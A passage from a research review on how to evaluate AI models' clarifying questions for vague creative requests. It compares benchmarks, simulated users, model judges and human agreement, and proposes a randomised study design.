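|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% | 52% |
| With a method that plans questions to reduce uncertainty | 62.4% | 56.4% | 53% |
| After imitating good simulated conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% | 90% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.2% | 5.2% | 93% |

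The third column suggests that the prompt made the model ask far more often but hardly improved its choice of when to ask. If 40 of 100 requests needed a question, the prompted model would make about 53 right decisions, while a model that never asked would make 60. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the model already had the ability to ask and was suppressing it until prompted.

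The trained models did much better, but they had practised on requests that the same researchers had made vague in the same way. On AmbigQA, the set of factual questions that Su and Cardie used, the version trained with reinforcement learning asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions. Its scores imply that about two thirds of the questions it asked for clarification on were ambiguous. A model that asked at random would have done nearly as well, because 57.5% of the questions in Su and Cardie's sample were ambiguous. The training may have partly taught the model to recognise how VagueBench removes details.

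Other researchers also count both needless questions and missed ones. When Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT, they found that methods that ask at similar rates can differ substantially in how often they decide correctly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another test, HiL-Bench, that penalises both kinds of mistake.

### What should a test measure?

Deciding correctly to ask a question helps little if the question is bad, so a developer needs to measure both how much missing information the assistant recovers and how much it recovers per question. Suppose a user asks for a card without saying that it should be funny, mention the coffee, fit in four lines and leave out his mother. An assistant that asks three questions and learns three of these details recovers 75% of them, or one per question. An assistant that asks one broad question and learns two recovers only 50%, but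 gets two per question.

Zhang and colleagues report how many details a model recovers per turn, counting only conversations in which it asked something. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80 on the vaguest requests, as high as the model trained by imitation. But it asked about only 3.6% of the 250 requests, so its score is based on nine conversations.

They also compare the final answer with the full list of details, and lower the score for missing details and unsupported assumptions. Penalizing assumptions makes sense for a laptop recommendation, where an invented budget could spoil the advice, but it makes less sense for a card, where the assistant has to make up most of what it writes. Only 4.4% of the requests in VagueBench ask for something creative.

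An assistant's clarifying questions are easier to score precisely if the task has one answer. *MIRA-Math* (2026) hides part of a maths problem and records whether the model's question obtains the missing hint. The paper notes that tests based on natural preferences are more realistic, but make it harder to measure how much a particular question helped.

A test should measure the user's effort separately, by recording the total time from the first message to the finished card, including reading drafts and asking for changes, and by asking people how much effort it took. Counting questions isn't enough, because one question about a marriage can take longer to answer than five about rhyme and length.

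Finally, the person who made the request should judge the result, because only they can say whether it is the card they wanted. Someone else can check details such as whether the card mentions the coffee.

No single kind of test covers all of this:

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vague and clear requests | Whether the assistant asks about the right requests | Whether the answers would have improved the result |
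| Simulated users with hidden goals | Which details the assistant recovers, and what happens if it doesn't ask | Whether real people could answer, or would bother to |
| Model judges | Obvious faults in thousands of results | Whether the person who asked likes the result |
| Live studies | Satisfaction, effort and mistakes people miss | Small differences, unless the study is large |
| Usage data | What people do with requests they care about | Why they do it |

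A single label also can't be right for everyone who sends the same request, as the example of the four users who wanted a Valentine's card showed. VagueBench has only two categories, asking and answering, so an assistant that offers three drafts would count as having answered too soon.

Usage data comes from real requests, but edits, retries and abandonment don't clearly show whether the user was satisfied. A user who asks for three more versions may be frustrated or may be enjoying the choice. One who leaves after the first draft may have used it or given up. Acceptance is also a doubtful sign of success, since people are more likely to accept a flawed response after answering the assistant's questions. A developer can learn more from usage data by randomly giving users different versions of the assistant and later asking a small share of them what happened.

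### Do simulated users predict what real users will prefer?

An assistant can improve with simulated users without getting better for real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant with different simulated users. In one version, they instructed a language model to play the user, which is the usual method. In another, they first trained the model playing the user on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The rest of the training was the same.

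They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing model, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
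| Trained with a model of real users, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with a model of real users, against trained with a role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing model had raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People noticed no improvement, so a developer who looked only at this score would have overestimated the benefit of the training. Using a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model of real users did.

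The choice of simulated user seems to matter most for open-ended work. On a separate test made from real conversations, the assistant trained with the model of real users met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing criteria than the assistant trained with the role-playing model. The difference wasn't significant for maths and coding.

This is a reason for caution about the training methods in the earlier section on simulated users, most of which used role-playing models, but it doesn't show that they all fail. Wu and colleagues trained COLLABLLM with a role-playing model, and people were more satisfied with it than with the original model. Suh and colleagues' experiment may also underestimate the value of clarifying questions, because people chose between replies at every turn, before a question could improve the next draft.

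Dou, Galley and colleagues (*SimulatorArena*, 2025) checked whether simulated users rate assistants as people do. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half of them on writing emails, creative pieces or blog posts. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile of their preferences and habits drawn from the real conversation, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistant. They compared these ratings with the people's own by rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

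| What they compared, for writing tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 27 averages, one for each assistant and type of document | 0.70 |
| 459 individual conversations | 0.33 |
| Nine overall averages, one for each assistant | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the first figure and present simulated users as a practical alternative to human evaluation. But developers usually want to know which assistant is better, and the third figure is more relevant to that. It is low partly because people gave seven of the nine assistants almost the same rating, between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10. For the same nine assistants, the correlation was 0.93 when it took the size of the differences into account. The simulated users could therefore identify the two poor assistants but couldn't reliably rank the seven good ones. They also had profiles taken from the conversations they were meant to predict, which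 a developer wouldn't have for new users.

Simulated users can also make an assistant look more capable than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users carry out the same 165 customer service tasks. The AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. Simulated users tended to give all the details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

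Making simulated users more realistic isn't simple. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with written criticism of its behaviour. The model scored 0.93 on a test of simulating users, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.58. Suh and colleagues would still want to know whether an assistant trained with this model works better for people.

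When a model plays the user in a test, the results can depend on which model it is and which people it stands in for. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success on shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when they changed only the model playing the user. They also compared simulated users with people in four countries. Within the United States, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of each gap may be an artefact, because the researchers grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in just five simulated attempts, and luck would have put some tasks in the wrong group, but that wouldn't explain why the gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

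In both customer service studies, people followed instructions that told them what to want. Simulated users may be even less reliable substitutes for someone who is still working out what they want from a poem. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking of the assistants holds.

### Do model judges agree with people about creative work?

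Estimates of how often model judges agree with people about creative writing range from little better than chance to about 90%. The estimates probably differ mainly because the judges have to compare different things.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI judges agreed with people's preferences between stories, using 2,480 pairs from Reddit. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time. Reward models trained on similar choices agreed 78% of the time.

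*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study by ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, used a harder test. It excluded texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs that differed greatly in length, which left 1,800 pairs that differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Model judges agreed with people 53.9% of the time and standard reward models 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning reached 81.8% in English, but two others of the same kind reached only 56.8% and 62.5%. A judge that does well on ordinary pairs may therefore be spotting mistakes, which won't help it choose between two competent cards.

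Model judges may also fail to distinguish between texts that people rate differently. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people gave human and AI stories similar average marks for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so no one could tell from its marks which AI wrote more creatively. For the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's marks and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

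A judge can do much better on some questions. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. Developers should therefore check a judge on the decisions they want it to make, and not rely on its record on other decisions.

Model judges also tend to rate conversations too generously. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a short scale, and overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again. But people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that an automatic check of the final result had marked as failures.

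### How far do people agree with each other?

If people disagree about a poem, no judge can match them all, but trained readers can agree closely. In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of writing experts scored the same texts, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Agreement was more mixed in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), where three readers scored Korean essays. All three rated each model's essays above the students' on average, but they ranked the models differently and agreed less about creativity than about total scores.

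Ordinary users seem to differ more. *SlopBench* (2026) reports an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who had voted on replies from unnamed models. On average, a person's own ranking of the models correlated only 0.04 with the overall ranking, though a different method of calculating the rankings gave 0.43. Rankings based on few votes can be unreliable, so some of this apparent disagreement may be noise.

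Dou and colleagues found 186 cases in which two people had written about the same topic with the same assistant. The two people gave their finished documents different ratings in 74.2% of cases, and the ratings differed by more than one point out of 10 in 42.5%. But the two also had different conversations with the assistant and ended up with different documents, so the differences in ratings reflect more than taste.

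Researchers often remove such disagreement when they build a test. *Beyond Correctness* includes only pairs on which at least two of three readers agreed. *CreativityPrism* (2025) dropped its story-writing questions because raters found them too subjective. This makes scores more reliable, but it also removes the cases where an assistant most needs to find out what a particular user likes.

### Some people like being asked more than others

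A label for each request, even a perfect one, would leave out how much the user likes being questioned. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes this preference in a test of how well assistants adapt to people. It uses 50 simulated users, each with nine conversation habits, including how they feel about clarifying questions and how much initiative they want the assistant to take. The assistant doesn't see the user's profile and has to learn these habits from ten sessions of five turns each.

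After every reply, the simulated user scores up to seven qualities, such as humour, formality and length, from 1 to 5. Remembering more about a user didn't guarantee higher scores. DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher than Qwen3 for likability, although it remembered fewer facts per user (17 compared with 43) and was less accurate (86% compared with 93%).

None of the seven scores directly measures whether the assistant asked as many questions as the user wanted. An assistant that keeps questioning someone who hates being questioned might lose points only indirectly. The researchers also generated the profiles at random, so the profiles don't show how many real people dislike questions. A simple addition would be to ask real users after each task whether the assistant asked too many questions, too few or about the right number. Zhou and colleagues included a question about this in their survey.

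### A better study

A sound study would start with people who already need to write something, such as a card for next week or a toast for a friend's wedding. Before they used the assistant, researchers would ask half of them whether they knew what they wanted, expected to recognise it when they saw it, or didn't mind what they got. The other half would not be asked, because thinking about the question might change what they want.

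The researchers would randomly give each person one of four assistants, all based on the same model:

1. One asks a question before it writes.
2. One shows three different drafts.
3. One writes a single draft and states its assumptions.
4. One decides for itself which of these to do.

Everyone could then ask for as many changes as they liked. The fourth assistant shows good judgement only if it does better than the best of the other three. If showing everyone three drafts works just as well, the fourth assistant's decisions have not improved the results.

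Participants would know that they had answered a question, but they needn't know that others had a different assistant. They would rate the finished card separately from the conversation. Those who answered a question could also compare unlabelled drafts written with and without their answers. Abandoned attempts would count as failures, since excluding them would favour an assistant whose questions drove people away.

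A week after giving the card, participants would say whether they had used it, whether they had changed it first, and whether they regretted any of it. They would also choose again between the finished card and the drafts they had rejected, which could show whether a preference formed during the conversation had lasted.

To find out whether people had become careless, the researchers would plant mistakes in a second task, so that nobody gave their husband a flawed card. Only a minority of the responses should contain a mistake, or people will learn to expect them. The researchers should also ask what people noticed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered no questions later said they had noticed or suspected 73% of the planted mistakes, and people who had answered questions said 63%. Each figure was about twice what the group had reported at the time. Some people may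 have overstated what they noticed, but not reporting a mistake doesn't prove that someone missed it.

Existing studies have already done much of this separately:

| Part of the study | Who has done it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| People's own requests | Tix, for short documents; Sayres and colleagues, for health questions | Proof that people needed the documents Tix's system wrote |
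| Random assignment | Zheng and colleagues, to two questions or none | Groups that get several drafts or a stated assumption |
| Unlabelled comparison by the requester | Tix; Suh and colleagues | A comparison of finished work after a question, several drafts or one draft |
| Total time | Wu and colleagues; Pranav M R and colleagues | The same comparison |
| Planted mistakes | Zheng and colleagues | Creative work |
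| Later regret | None of these studies | All of it |

The full study would have to be large. If one assistant satisfied 80% of people and another satisfied 90%, researchers would need about 200 people per group, or 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a four-point difference, as in Kim and colleagues' trial of DiscoverLLM, would take about 1,400 people per group. Testing whether the best reply depends on how settled the user's standard is would take even more people. Researchers could therefore start by comparing people who know what they want with people who would only recognise it when they saw it, because the predictions differ most for these two groups.
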